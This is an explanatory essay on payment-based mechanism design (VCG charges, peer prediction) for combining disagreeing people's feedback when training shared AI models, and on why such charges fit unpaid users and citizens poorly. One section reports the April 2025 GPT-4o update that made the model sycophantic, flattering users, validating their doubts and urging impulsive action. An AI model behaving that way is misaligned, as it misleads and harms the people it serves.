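# Why payment mechanisms built on quasilinear utility fit poorly with unpaid users and public stakeholders

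## How can payments make honest reporting the best choice?

Mechanism design is the branch of economics that studies rules for making joint decisions when each person has private information, usually about what they want. One standard tool is to charge each person for the effect their stated wishes have on everybody else. Under certain assumptions, nobody can then gain by lying. Economists developed the idea in the 1960s and 1970s for auctions and for public works such as bridges. Researchers have recently applied it to AI, because developers train AI models on feedback from many people who disagree with each other.

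The disagreement matters most for a shared model, an AI model that behaves the same way for every user. If some people want it to answer questions about medicine doses and others want it to refer the questioner to a pharmacist, how the developer combines their feedback determines who will be disappointed.

Developers mostly combine people's feedback through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) outlines the procedure. People compare pairs of responses and mark the better one. The developer pools these comparisons and trains the model on them, either directly or through a reward model, which is a function that estimates from the comparisons how much people like a given response. The procedure has no step for deciding how to reconcile people who want different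 things.

The word "participant" covers four groups whose feedback counts. A paid annotator compares responses for a wage and may never use the finished model. An unpaid user rates responses while trying to get something else done. A citizen in a public process helps set rules for a model that may affect them whether or not they use it. An organisation buying a service already pays the developer and wants a model that suits its business.

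### Why exaggeration pays

Suppose the developer is considering a change to the shared model's behaviour that is worth +30 to participant A, -20 to B and -5 to C, in some common unit. The developer asks each participant for their number, adds up the answers and makes the change if the total is above zero. If everyone answers honestly, the total is +5 and the change goes ahead.

B can stop it by saying -30. The total falls to -5, the model stays the same, and B has avoided a loss of 20 at no cost. A might expect this and say +300. After a few rounds of such reasoning, the developer can learn very little from the numbers about what anybody wants.

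RLHF does not ask for numbers, but participants can exaggerate in it all the same. Theorists usually assume that a person who attaches reward r(y) to response y picks it over response z with probability

```
exp(r(y)) / ( exp(r(y)) + exp(r(z)) )
```

so that a mild preference produces mixed choices and a strong one produces consistent choices. Someone who slightly prefers short answers, and who picks the shorter one every single time, leaves the same record as someone who cares about little else.

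*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) examines how much damage dishonest reporting can do. In its model, several labelers (the people who compare responses) each answer as if they had whatever preferences would move the final model in their favor. The paper proves that two published methods for learning from people who disagree can be manipulated. For one of them, it also shows that a single strategic labeler can, in the worst case, reduce the trained model's average value from near the best attainable to almost nothing. The labeler in that proof disagrees strongly with everyone else and overstates a preference about a feature of the responses that nobody, including the labeler, cares about. The proof shows that the method has no guarantee against such a loss, but it doesn't estimate how often real annotators behave this way.

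### What voting alone cannot do

A mechanism is a rule that turns participants' reports into a decision and, in some cases, payments. A participant's type is their private information, here their true preferences over the model's behaviour. Their report is what they tell the mechanism, which may differ from their type. A mechanism is truthful (also called "strategyproof" or "dominant-strategy incentive compatible") if an honest report is at least as good for each participant as any other report, whatever the others report. This standard is demanding because it requires that participants have no reason to guess what others will report.

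According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), a survey written for that year's economics prize, any outcome that people reach in equilibrium under some set of rules, however elaborate, can also be reached by a mechanism that asks them for their types and gives them reason to answer honestly. Economists call this the revelation principle. It means a designer can consider only such mechanisms without missing any achievable outcome.

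Majority voting between two options is truthful without payments, because nobody gains by voting against the option they prefer. But votes don't record how much each person cares, so the change above would lose two to one, even though A would gain more than B and C together would lose.

With three or more options, almost no voting rule can guarantee even truthfulness. A voter who likes option *a* best, then *b*, then *c*, and who knows that *a* has no chance, does better to vote for *b*. The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem covers voting rules in which chance plays no role, at least three outcomes can win, and voters may rank the outcomes in any order. The only such rule that never rewards a false ballot is dictatorship, where one voter, fixed in advance, always gets their favourite. Gibbard (1973) proved this in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, and Mark Satterthwaite reached the same result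 two years later.

Kleine Buening and colleagues extended the theorem to model training. Without further assumptions, a truthful RLHF method must either follow one fixed labeler, whose interests may conflict with everyone else's, or choose between two fixed options, both of which may be nearly worthless. In either case, with k labelers, its worst-case welfare is at most 1/k of the best possible, no matter how much data it has.

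The theorem doesn't apply to every case, such as rules that draw lots or people whose preferences follow a known pattern. Economists have most often used money to get around it. Nisan calls money an "escape route" in the textbook chapter *Introduction to Mechanism Design (for Computer Scientists)* and gives two reasons why it works. Money measures how much a person prefers one outcome to another, which a ranking cannot do. It can also pass from one person to another, so the mechanism can attach a price to a report.

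### The charge

To use money in this way, the theory needs an assumption about what money means to people. The usual one is quasilinear utility:

```
u = v(decision) − payment
```

Here v is the decision's value to the participant in units of money, and u is what the participant tries to maximize. A's +30 means that A would pay up to 30 to have the change made. It also means that paying 25 would not alter how much A values the change, and that a unit of money matters equally to A whether A is rich or poor.

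According to the Royal Swedish Academy, economists generally believed until about 1970 that people would never reveal what a public good was worth to them, because each could hope to pay less by pretending not to want it. Edward Clarke in 1971 and Theodore Groves in 1973 showed that suitable payments would lead people with quasilinear utility to reveal it. William Vickrey had found the core idea in 1961 in an auction where the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. If the top bids are 10 and 8, the winner pays 8. A bidder's own bid determines whether they win but not the price they pay, so they gain nothing by bidding less than the item is worth to them.

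The general version bears all three names. The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism picks the decision with the highest total reported value and makes each participant pay for the loss they cause the others. To write the charge down, let O_i(d) be the total value that everyone except participant i reports for decision d, and let d* be the decision that the mechanism picks. Then i pays

```
p_i = max O_i(d) − O_i(d*)
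```

where the maximum runs over all available decisions. The first term is the best the others could have done had i not taken part. The second is what they get. For most participants the two are equal and the charge is zero. A participant owes something only if their report changes the decision, and so economists speak of a pivotal charge.

In the example, B and C together value the change at -25. Without A, the model would have stayed as it was, which is worth zero to them. A's report changes the decision and leaves them 25 worse off, so A pays 25 and keeps a net gain of 5. B and C pay nothing because neither one's report changes the decision. The table shows what happens when one of the three misreports.

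| Reports | Total | Decision | Charges | Result for the one who misreports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All honest | +5 | Change made | A pays 25 | (none) |
| B says -30 | -5 | No change | B pays 25 | B ends at -25; honesty gives -20 |
| C says -15 | -5 | No change | B pays 15, C pays 10 | C ends at -10; honesty gives -5 |
| A says +20 | -5 | No change | B pays 15 | A ends at 0; honesty gives +5 |
| A says +100 | +75 | Change made | A pays 25 | A ends at +5, as with honesty |

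B no longer gains by exaggerating. Doing so still blocks the change, but B pays 25 to avoid a loss of 20. In effect, B can block the change by paying what it is worth to A and C together, which is 25. If B's true loss were 26, B would gain by paying, and blocking would also be better for the three as a group.

### Why it works for everyone

The general proof takes only a few lines, and Nisan gives it in much this form. Put the charge into participant i's utility:

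```
u_i = v_i(d*) − p_i
    = [ v_i(d*) + O_i(d*) ] − max O_i(d)
```

The last term depends only on what the others report, so i cannot change it and wants the decision that makes the bracket as large as possible. The mechanism picks the decision that maximises i's *reported* value plus O_i. If i reports honestly, that sum equals the bracket, so the mechanism picks the decision i would have picked, and i cannot do better by lying. This holds even if the others lie, because O_i consists of their reports, whether or not those are accurate.

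The second line uses additivity in money. It adds O_i(d*), which comes from a payment, to v_i(d*), which measures how much i likes a decision. Quasilinear utility allows this because it treats the two as the same kind of quantity. If paying 25 instead left A so short of cash that the change no longer seemed worth 30, A's value would depend on A's payment. There would then be no single number v_A to put in the bracket, and the proof would fail at the first line.

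Ausubel and Milgrom restate a 1979 theorem in *The Lovely but Lonely Vickrey Auction*. Under weak conditions on the possible values, VCG is the only mechanism in which people report their values directly, truthful reporting is the best choice, the outcome is always efficient and losing bidders pay nothing. A designer who wants different charges therefore has to give up one of those properties.

The first of two qualifications for users of an AI model is that some of them lose. B and C end up 20 and 5 worse off than before the change, and the mechanism pays them nothing. Whether this breaks the participation constraint, the requirement that nobody does worse by taking part than by staying out, depends on what happens to those who stay out. Nisan sets the value of staying out at zero. On that baseline, the pivotal charge is guaranteed to satisfy the constraint only if no participant has a negative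 value for any decision, and B and C both have negative values for the change. With a shared model, though, B cannot avoid the change by staying out. A's and C's values alone add up to +25, so the change would go ahead and B would lose the same 20. Against that baseline, an honest participant never does worse by taking part, though this may not satisfy B.

The other qualification is that the incentive to be honest can be weak when many people take part. Truthfulness means only that honesty is at least as good as any other report, so a lie can be almost as good. Friedman's *Tactics To Reveal Truth* explains the charge for a two-party election, and a reader's comment on the essay imagines hundreds of millions of voters who each expect that the result will not be close. Each then feels safe claiming a value of thousands of dollars, and later a million. If the result does turn out close, millions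 of people owe ruinous sums. This doesn't contradict the proof, since none of these voters gains by exaggerating. But only participants who tip the decision are penalized for a false report, and among millions of users hardly anyone expects to tip it.

The mechanism works in practice in a setting that suits it well. *The VCG Auction in Theory and Practice* (Varian and Harris, 2014) describes how Google moved the auction for its contextual advertisements (those matched to the text of a web page) to a version of VCG in late 2012. The bidders are businesses that expect to pay and can put a price on a click. Google had shelved the idea ten years earlier, partly because VCG was harder to explain to advertisers than the auction they already knew. Ausubel and Milgrom, writing about auctions in general, call practical uses of Vickrey's design "rare at best". Several research groups have since designed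 VCG-style payments for RLHF, although Kleine Buening and colleagues regard such payments as often impractical.

### The money left over

Giving A's payment of 25 to B and C may seem fair, since their losses total exactly 25, but it could reward them for exaggerating those losses. Suppose the developer announces this plan and B reports -24 instead of -20. The total is still positive, at +1, so the change still goes ahead, but A's charge rises to 29 and B collects 24 for a loss of 20. Splitting the money equally among the three does not solve the problem, because B's exaggeration still raises the amount to be split from 25 to 29, which increases B's share.

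The Royal Swedish Academy calls this the main drawback of the mechanism. Sharing the surplus among participants removes their reason to report honestly, and discarding it wastes money. The developer could keep it, but would then earn money whenever one participant overrode the rest. Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet found in 1979 that the budget can balance if honest reporting only has to be each participant's best choice on average, given what they believe about the others. Under their version, however, some people would rather not take part once they know their own preferences, so it works only where participation is compulsory.

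### What the guarantee assumes

Apart from the surplus, the case for VCG rests on four assumptions:

- Money can change hands, and utility is quasilinear. Participants can pay, the organiser can collect, and a unit of money matters equally at every level of wealth.
- The designer knows the type space, the set of all preferences that participants might have. Nisan's chapter treats this set as common knowledge. Without it the designer cannot be sure that the form has room for an honest answer. A participant who objects to a change in some conversations and welcomes it in others has no truthful way to fill in a single number.
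- Participants report once. The proof counts the value of one decision and one payment. It leaves out anything a participant might gain later from what today's report gives away or sets in motion.
- Participants act separately, and each has one account. The proof compares one person's honest report with the same person's lie while everyone else's reports stay fixed, so it does not cover two people who change their reports together. Ausubel and Milgrom list collusion, and bidders who pose as several people, among the mechanism's weaknesses.

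## How have payment mechanisms been applied to training shared AI models?

Payments are most likely to work when organisations buy a model together, because organisations have budgets and expect a bill. A charge for influence becomes part of their agreement on how to split the cost. *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) analyses this case in detail. In it, a platform fine-tunes (further trains) one language model for several groups at once, such as the departments of a company or the hospitals of a city. The groups share core values but have different priorities, and a separate model for each would cost too much.

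### How groups can gain by misreporting

Each group i reports its number of members, w_i, and a reward model that scores every possible response between 0 and 1. A group can lie about either. Each member values the finished model at v_i, the average score that the group's true reward model gives to the finished model's responses. The group's utility is v_i times its number of members, minus what it pays, so the set-up assumes quasilinear utility.

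The platform looks for the model θ that maximises

```
w_1·v_1(θ) + ... + w_n·v_n(θ) − D(θ, θ_0)
```

where D is a divergence penalty. It grows as the responses drift away from those of the initial model θ_0. Developers use similar penalties in ordinary RLHF. Without one, training would push the model towards always giving the single response with the highest total score.

A small example shows how a group can exploit this rule. Suppose the model can answer a question about medicine doses by stating the dose or by referring the questioner to a pharmacist, and the initial model does each half the time. There are two groups with one member each. Group 1 scores the dose at 1 and the referral at 0.5, and group 2 does the reverse. Under the most common penalty (the Kullback-Leibler divergence, here with a strength of 1), the trained model gives each response with a probability proportional to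 its initial probability times e raised to its total score. If both groups are honest, each response has a total score of 1.5, so the model still gives each one half the time, and group 1 values this outcome at 0.75.

Group 1 can do better by lowering its reported score for the referral, the response it likes least, to 0. The totals become 1.5 and 1.0, the model states the dose 62 percent of the time, and group 1's value, by its true scores, rises to 0.81. Sun and colleagues prove that some misreport of this kind gives a group more value than honest reporting, whatever the other groups report, as long as the group isn't indifferent between all responses and its lowest true score is above zero. If its lowest score is already zero, the group can't lower it further and has to work out how changing its other scores would shift the model, but the proof suggests that a profitable lie will usually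 exist.

### The adapted charge

The platform can remove the gain from lying with a version of the VCG charge. This version differs only in counting the divergence penalty along with the other groups' values, both in the best result available without group i and in the result they actually get. In the example, group 1 pays 0.03 and is left with 0.72 if it is honest, but pays 0.12 and is left with 0.69 if it scores the referral at 0.

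The usual VCG proof still applies, so a group can't gain by inflating its size or distorting its scores. The charge is never negative, and an honest group's utility after the charge is never negative either. This last guarantee depends on scores being nonnegative, which means a group that would pay to keep the model from answering certain questions at all has no way to report that.

The charge also requires an objective that is a sum of the groups' values. Some training methods instead try to raise the value of the worst-off group, or multiply the groups' values together. Sun and colleagues note that their payment doesn't work for either kind of objective, because one group's term can't be separated from the rest.

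### Payment equivalence

Payment equivalence severely limits a platform's ability to find a milder charge that still keeps groups honest. A training rule has this property if any two payment rules that keep groups honest under it differ, for each group, only by an amount that the group's own report cannot affect.

Roughly, the argument compares two reports, r and r′, that lead to slightly different models. A group whose true preferences are r must not gain by reporting r′, so r′ can't be too cheap compared with r. A group whose true preferences are r′ must not gain by reporting r, so r′ can't be too expensive either. When the two reports are close together, these limits on the price difference almost coincide. A chain of small steps then fixes the price difference between any two reports it can connect, so the designer can choose only a lump sum.

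Group sizes are whole numbers, so the chain has gaps. Sun and colleagues close them by noting that a group that gives every response the same score has no effect on the model, whatever size it claims, and this links the different sizes. They can then prove payment equivalence for every continuous training rule of the kind above. A rule is continuous if similar reports lead to similar models, as they do under the Kullback-Leibler penalty.

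The platform may give a group a rebate that depends on what the other groups said, but it cannot discount the price of influence. If it also never wants to pay money out, it must charge every group at least the adapted VCG amount. A designer who finds these charges too high for the participants must either bring in outside money or change the training rule. For example, Wojtowicz and colleagues use a rule that counts only which response people prefer, not how strongly they prefer it, and needs no payments.

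### Tests and computing costs

Sun and colleagues tested the charge with Llama-2 7B, a small language model whose weights Meta had published. In one test, the first group wanted harmless answers and the second wanted humorous ones. In the other, one group judged summaries of Reddit posts by their quality and the other by their faithfulness to the original. The ratio of the two groups' sizes was 3:7, 5:5 or 7:3.

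The researchers tried two kinds of misreport. In the simpler one, a group overstated its size, which requires no knowledge of the other group. In the second, a group scaled up its own scores and subtracted part of the other group's. Both misreports gave the group a model it valued more, but once the charge applied, honest reporting gave it the highest utility in every case.

Reward models stood in for the groups in these tests, so no human participant had to decide whether to lie. The results confirm that the incentives match the theory's predictions on a real language model's outputs. They don't show that a hospital could write down its reward model or would trust the bill. To simplify training, the researchers trained each model on a single reward model, blended the trained models in different proportions, and picked the best blend from that limited set.

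With full training, calculating the charges would take a lot of computation. Each group's charge depends on the model the platform would have trained without that group, which takes another training run to produce. Three departments would require four runs in all, which a large company might accept, but a million users treated as separate groups would require a million and one.

The paper offers two shortcuts. The platform can search the intermediate versions saved during the main run for the best substitute. This takes almost no extra computation, but a group's own report has shaped those versions, so the guarantee of honesty no longer holds strictly. Alternatively, the platform can train the comparison models only partway. Honesty then remains optimal, but the charge can be negative, in which case the platform would owe the group money.

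Errors in measuring preferences do less damage. If the platform measures each score with an error of at most ε, a group can gain at most 2ε per member by lying about its scores.

*Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (Landolt, Maddux et al., 2025) addresses another practical obstacle: most people can't state their preferences as numbers. Its algorithm asks each participant to choose between pairs of options, estimates costs from the answers, and calculates VCG payments from those estimates. Honesty is then only approximately optimal. The bound on what a participant can gain by lying shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of questions, so halving it takes about four times as many questions. The feedback takes the same form as in RLHF, but the application is an electricity grid whose operator pays households to shift their heating or laundry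 to other hours, and each household gets its own schedule.

### Advertisers

Advertisers fit the theory about as well as departments do, because they already bid for attention and can put a price on it. In *Mechanism Design for Large Language Models*, Dütting, Mirrokni and colleagues (2023) design an auction for space that displays AI-generated ads. Their example has two fictitious bidders, Stingray Resort and Maui Airlines. A language model can write one ad for both, about flying to Hawaii with the airline and staying at the resort.

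Each advertiser submits a single bid and a language model that writes the kind of text the advertiser wants. The auction builds the advertisement one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In one version, the probability of each next token is the average of the probabilities from the advertisers' models, weighted by their bids. Following Vickrey's idea, the price depends on the lowest bid that would still have got the advertiser the token it prefers.

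Dütting and colleagues decided that asking advertisers for their full preferences was unrealistic, because an advertiser would need to value every possible set of probabilities over tokens, which is harder than producing the text it likes best. The auction instead treats the submitted model as a hint about what the advertiser wants and uses the bid to set that model's weight. As Sun and colleagues point out, the design doesn't address advertisers who misrepresent their preferences. The auction combines the models' outputs without training any models.

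Several designs from 2026 continue in this direction. *Mechanism Design for Quality-Preserving LLM Advertising* holds a separate auction for each segment of a response. *LLM Advertisement based on Neuron Auctions* sells interventions inside the model, with prices based on how many of a brand's associated neurons the advertiser may alter. *Evaluating and Pricing Advertisements in AI-Generated Responses* gives higher bidders more candidate responses and bases prices on the estimated probability that readers will click. *Incentive-Aware Multi-Fidelity Optimization for Generative Advertising in Large Language Models* calculates VCG payments during the search for the best output to reduce the computation they require.

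*Inference Auctions* (2026) uses VCG payments to charge a model provider's users for their place in the request-processing schedule. Users cannot pay to change the model's behaviour. Like the advertising auctions, this one sells something much narrower than influence over how a shared model treats everyone.

### Charging individual labelers

In *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, Park, Liu and colleagues (2024) apply the charge to the individuals whose feedback trains the model. Each labeler gives a "probabilistic opinion" by dividing a total of 1 among the candidate answers according to how much they like each, instead of picking one. A rule then merges everyone's opinions into one, and the developer trains the model on the result.

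To show how a labeler can manipulate the merged opinion, the paper uses a rule that takes the lowest figure any labeler gave to each answer and rescales these figures to add up to 1. Suppose there are two answers, and one labeler holds the opinion (0.6, 0.4) while all the others hold (0.2, 0.8). If everyone is honest, the lowest figures are 0.2 and 0.4, and the merged opinion is (1/3, 2/3). If the first labeler reports (13/15, 2/15) instead, the lowest figures are 0.2 and 2/15, and the merged opinion becomes (0.6, 0.4), which matches their true opinion. Since the rule uses only the lowest figures, the lie works regardless of how many other labelers there are.

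The remedy is again a VCG charge. Each labeler pays for the loss to the others, measured as the extra statistical distance between the others' opinions and the merged one. Park and colleagues prove that honesty is then each labeler's best choice, and that the merged opinion minimises the total distance. This scheme needs much less computation than the one for groups, because it compares opinions about answers and doesn't require training a second model.

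The harder part is making labelers pay. Park and colleagues acknowledge that most RLHF systems impose no such cost, but they think doing so is reasonable and possible, especially where everyone has to share one model. They suggest that a government agency might come to regulate large models and could impose the cost through taxes, or that a company such as OpenAI could impose it through what they call negative payment to labelers.

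A company could deduct a negative payment from a hired labeler's wages by offering a flat fee per question and subtracting the charge. The fee doesn't depend on the labeler's answer, so it would leave the incentive intact. Taxation could in principle reach people who earn nothing from labeling, but the paper doesn't describe how a tax office would calculate what someone owes for giving an opinion about a chatbot's answer.

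The model also assumes that labelers care about the merged opinion, and that one unit of distance from it is worth the same amount of money to each of them. A hired annotator may not care about the merged opinion at all, in which case a charge for influence gives them little reason to report honestly or even read the responses.

### Paying for careful work

Developers who hire annotators often don't want the annotators' personal preferences. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) quotes OpenAI's account of InstructGPT, an early language model trained with RLHF, in which the researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. The researchers wrote the annotators' instructions, answered questions about difficult cases, and tended to reject applicants who agreed with them less than 75 percent of the time. A charge for influence would make little sense here, because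 the annotators' job is to apply somebody else's standard and the company's concern is that they might do so carelessly.

Economists use different kinds of payment for influence over a model and for labeling work, although the literature often puts the two together. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026), for instance, discusses VCG-style fine-tuning alongside payments for honest labeling. VCG-style fine-tuning charges participants for their influence, whereas a company that rewards labeling pays participants for attentive, honest answers.

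*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) considers a company that hires annotators, cannot see how much effort they make, and has to choose a pay scheme that leads them to make enough. A common solution is to mix in questions whose answers the company has already checked, and to give bonuses or penalties based on how the annotator answers them. However, according to *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025), preference data typically has no true label, because two careful people may legitimately prefer different responses.

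Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan (2025), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback*, model annotators who choose both how hard to work and whether to report their findings honestly. They define three properties that a good pay scheme should have, which concern uninformed answers, honest reporting and effort. They propose a scheme called Acyclic Peer Agreement, which they hope to prove has all three.

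Peer prediction, the wider family of such methods, pays people by comparing their answers with other people's, so the company doesn't need to know the correct answers. Suppose one of two summaries is better, each is equally likely to be the better one, and a careful annotator identifies it 70 percent of the time. An annotator who judges summary A to be better can expect another careful annotator to agree 58 percent of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). Someone who picks without reading will match a careful annotator only half the time. A bonus for agreement therefore rewards annotators for reading the summaries and reporting what they judged.

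The same bonus works badly when people have different tastes. Suppose neither summary is better, and everyone knows that three quarters of annotators prefer the shorter one. An annotator who prefers the longer one has a 25 percent chance of the bonus if they answer honestly and a 75 percent chance if they say they prefer the shorter one. The developer would end up paying the minority to hide their preference, which would then be missing from the data.

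The newest scheme, from *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), asks people to rank items and pays them for each pair they put in the same order as a randomly chosen peer. Its guarantee holds if each honest comparison is more likely to match the peer's than to contradict it, even given everything else the person knows. Standard statistical models of ranking satisfy this condition when the items have one true order and each person sees it with some error. These models allow for differences in accuracy, but not for two groups with opposite ideas of what a good response is.

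Where the condition holds and the peers are honest, an honest report gives a person at least as good a chance of reaching any given level of pay as any other report. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (Zhang, Pennock and colleagues, 2025) had proposed this standard a year earlier. The standard covers anyone who prefers more money to less, including people who dislike risk, so it doesn't need quasilinear utility as VCG does. But it assumes that people care about their pay and don't care what the developer does with their answers. A participant who badly wants the model to change may be willing to give up the bonus by answering dishonestly.

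Paying annotators for accuracy can also become prohibitively expensive as AI suggestions improve, as Bastani and Cachon showed. An annotator who copies a nearly perfect suggestion is almost always right, so careful work earns hardly anything extra. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) describes this result and proposes a payment scheme to avoid the problem.

### Who would pay

The table lists who pays in the main schemes.

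| Scheme | Who pays | What the money is for |
|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | Departments or hospitals | Influence on a shared model |
| Dütting and colleagues | Advertisers | Influence on one piece of text |
| Park and colleagues | Labelers, through taxes or negative payment | Influence on the merged opinion |
| Landolt and colleagues | A grid operator | Households' flexibility |
| Chen and colleagues | Whoever commissions the evaluation | Honest rankings |

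Apart from the suggestion about taxation, every payer here is an organisation or a worker with wages to deduct from. *Users as Annotators* (2025) similarly says that research on annotation incentives typically assumes contracted, professional annotators. Its own method uses ordinary users and does not pay them. It shows a user responses from two models, one known to be better, and weights the user's feedback according to which they prefer.

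In *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, Hao and Duan (2026) also adjust the weight given to each person instead of paying them. They consider it costly to settle a payment with a mobile user for every query, and note that existing payment schemes for fine-tuning mostly handle a single round of reports.

*Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) describes a scheme in which verified members of the affected public put a special governance currency towards running an AI agent or halting it. The formula gives more weight to broad support than to large sums, so five supporters who give 4 each outweigh one objector who gives 36. These contributions decide whether the agent may run and help determine how much computing power it gets, but they don't train it to behave differently. Chandra and colleagues recommend the scheme for agents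 with a definable community, such as one that allocates a town's resources. They consider it a poor fit for general-purpose consumer chatbots, partly because the community of people with a stake in them has no clear boundary.

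## Why not charge or pay the users and citizens?

A developer can invoice a hospital or an advertiser, but it can't easily bill someone who clicks thumbs-down under a chatbot's answer. Users on a free plan have given the company no means of payment, and subscribers have agreed to pay for access, not for giving feedback. Clicking earns users nothing, so if they heard it might cost them money, they could stop without losing anything. Many of the citizens who take part in a public consultation about an AI model have no dealings with the developer.

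### Leaving costs nothing

Under VCG, saying nothing has the same effect as reporting zero, which never changes the decision and so never incurs a charge. Park and colleagues suggested that a government could collect the charges through taxes. That would reach people who had never signed up for the model, but anyone who kept quiet would still owe nothing. A state could also fine people for silence, as Australia fines people who don't vote, but a company has no power to do this.

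People who don't submit a report still get whatever model the others choose. VCG satisfies the participation constraint relative to that baseline, but the constraint leaves out the time and attention that reporting takes. People who expect to gain less than the effort is worth will drop out, and the mechanism will use only the remaining reports.

Suppose a change to the model would be worth $50 to each of ten users and cost each of a thousand others $1. The ten would gain $500 and the thousand would lose $1,000, so the change should not happen. But nobody in the larger group has much reason to spend time reporting a $1 loss, and none of them does. The ten all report their gains truthfully, so the mechanism records a total of +$500 and makes the change. It charges nobody, because nobody who reported objects.

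People with strong feelings are more likely to rate, even when rating is free. The possibility of being charged worsens this bias by giving people with mild views or little money to spare another reason not to take part.

### The GPT-4o update

Ratings from people who neither pay nor receive anything can still change a model for everyone, as OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes. In late April 2025, an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals and decides how much weight each gets. This update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks.

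OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users sometimes favour the more agreeable answer, and the new signal from their ratings probably amplified the shift. OpenAI gave no figure for how much the ratings contributed, and it listed changes to memory and fresher data among the other possible causes.

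Users also influenced the decision to launch. Before the release, OpenAI ran an A/B test, which gives different versions of a product to different users, and the small number of people who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers had reported that its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the users' response. It completed the rollout on Friday, April 25, could see by Sunday that something was wrong, and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

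Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that anybody rated dishonestly. People who enjoyed a flattering answer apparently clicked thumbs-up, and a mechanism that rewards honesty would have given them no reason to rate differently. A pivotal charge could in principle have made them pay for the harm to others, but only if the people harmed by flattery had reported their losses, which someone who has just enjoyed hearing a bad idea praised is unlikely to do.

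None of OpenAI's remedies involved money. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributed the error to too much focus on short-term feedback. The company promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction and to let them adjust ChatGPT's behaviour, which would make the model somewhat less shared. In its later account, published a few days afterwards, it also committed to blocking launches over concerns about behaviour even when A/B tests look good.

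### One report among a million

Suppose that OpenAI, or anyone else, did manage to attach a pivotal charge to each rating. In a large population the charge would almost never fall due. Take n participants who each gain or lose 1 from a change, with each equally likely to be on either side. One report can alter the decision only when the reports split exactly in half, and for large n the chance of that is

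```
P(tie) ≈ √( 2 / (π·n) )
```

which comes to 0.0008 for a million people. If ties count in favour of the change, every supporter is decisive in a tie. Without any one of them, the others would lean against the change by 1, so each supporter owes 1. A participant's expected charge is therefore at most 0.0008. If the stakes are a dollar each, that is less than a tenth of a cent. About 1,250 decisions would go by for each one that produced a bill, and that bill would go to half a million people at once.

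Even this overstates how often one person matters. The calculation treats each participant as a coin flip, and *The Mathematics and Statistics of Voting Power* (Gelman, Katz and Tuerlinckx) criticises that model for fitting real elections poorly. If each of the million people backs the change with a probability of 51 percent instead of 50, the chance of a tie drops to about 1 in 10^90.

Usually nobody knows in advance which way a population leans. If every level of support from 0 to 100 percent is equally likely, then every possible count of supporters is equally likely, and the chance of a tie is 1/(n + 1), or about one in a million. *Standard Voting Power Indexes Don't Work* tested both patterns on American and European elections and found that this one fits better, with the chance of a decisive vote roughly proportional to 1/n. *A new argument for estimating the probability that your vote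 will be decisive* (2024) presents the philosopher Toby Ord's argument for why the chance seldom falls much lower. It can't be far below 1/n as long as the likely vote shares cluster around a single peak and the underdog has a real chance of winning. At one in a million, the expected charge on a one-dollar stake is a ten-thousandth of a cent.

Small charges do have the advantage of shrinking the surplus that the mechanism collects and cannot hand back without spoiling the incentives. In 1976, Tideman and Tullock promoted the pivotal charge as a way to make public decisions in *A New and Superior Process for Making Social Choices*, and conjectured that the total might vanish in large populations. Sinn (1986), in *Sufficient Conditions for a Vanishing Clarke Tax*, worked out when it does, for decisions about how much of a public good to buy. Each charge depends on the square of the gap between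 a citizen's share of the cost and what one more unit is worth to them. In a population of n, both numbers are around 1/n, so the squared gap is around 1/n², and n of these squared gaps add up to about 1/n of the spending. The result holds as long as people's relative differences grow more slowly than the square root of the population. But it concerns only the total, and Sinn also warns that the charge ignores a person's budget and could in principle bankrupt someone.

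The expected benefit of taking part shrinks along with the charge. If the million stakes vary around a typical size of $1 instead of all being equal, someone with a $1 stake who reports honestly can expect to gain about $0.0004 from having a say, before the pivotal charge takes half of it. The benefit grows with the square of the stake, because someone who cares ten times as much is ten times as likely to tip the decision and gains ten times as much if they do. People with large stakes are therefore far more likely to find reporting worthwhile.

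People who consider others' interests have a reason to take part that doesn't shrink in this way. As Ord points out about voting, the chance of being decisive falls roughly as 1/n while the total value at stake for everyone rises with n, so the two cancel. A large feedback system that relies on unpaid people may depend heavily on this motive.

### When a lie pays anyway

A plain yes-or-no vote needs no charge, since people vote truthfully without payments. Under a rule that adds up numbers, the isolated participant's gain from lying may be tiny too, making a charge unnecessary, but that depends on how large a number the form accepts.

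If we remove the charge from the earlier example of a million participants with stakes of plus or minus 1, the total of everyone else's reports usually lands within about 1,000 of zero. A supporter who writes +10 instead of +1 changes the outcome only if that total lies between -10 and -1, which happens about 0.4 percent of the time. If the form accepts +1,000, the same supporter can write that and raise the chance of getting the change from 50 percent to 84 percent.

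The pivotal charge deters huge exaggerations but costs honest people almost nothing in a large population. The supporter who writes +1,000 can expect to pay about 157 for a change worth 1. A cap on reports would stop most of the exaggeration without money, but it would also prevent people with unusually large stakes from reporting them in full.

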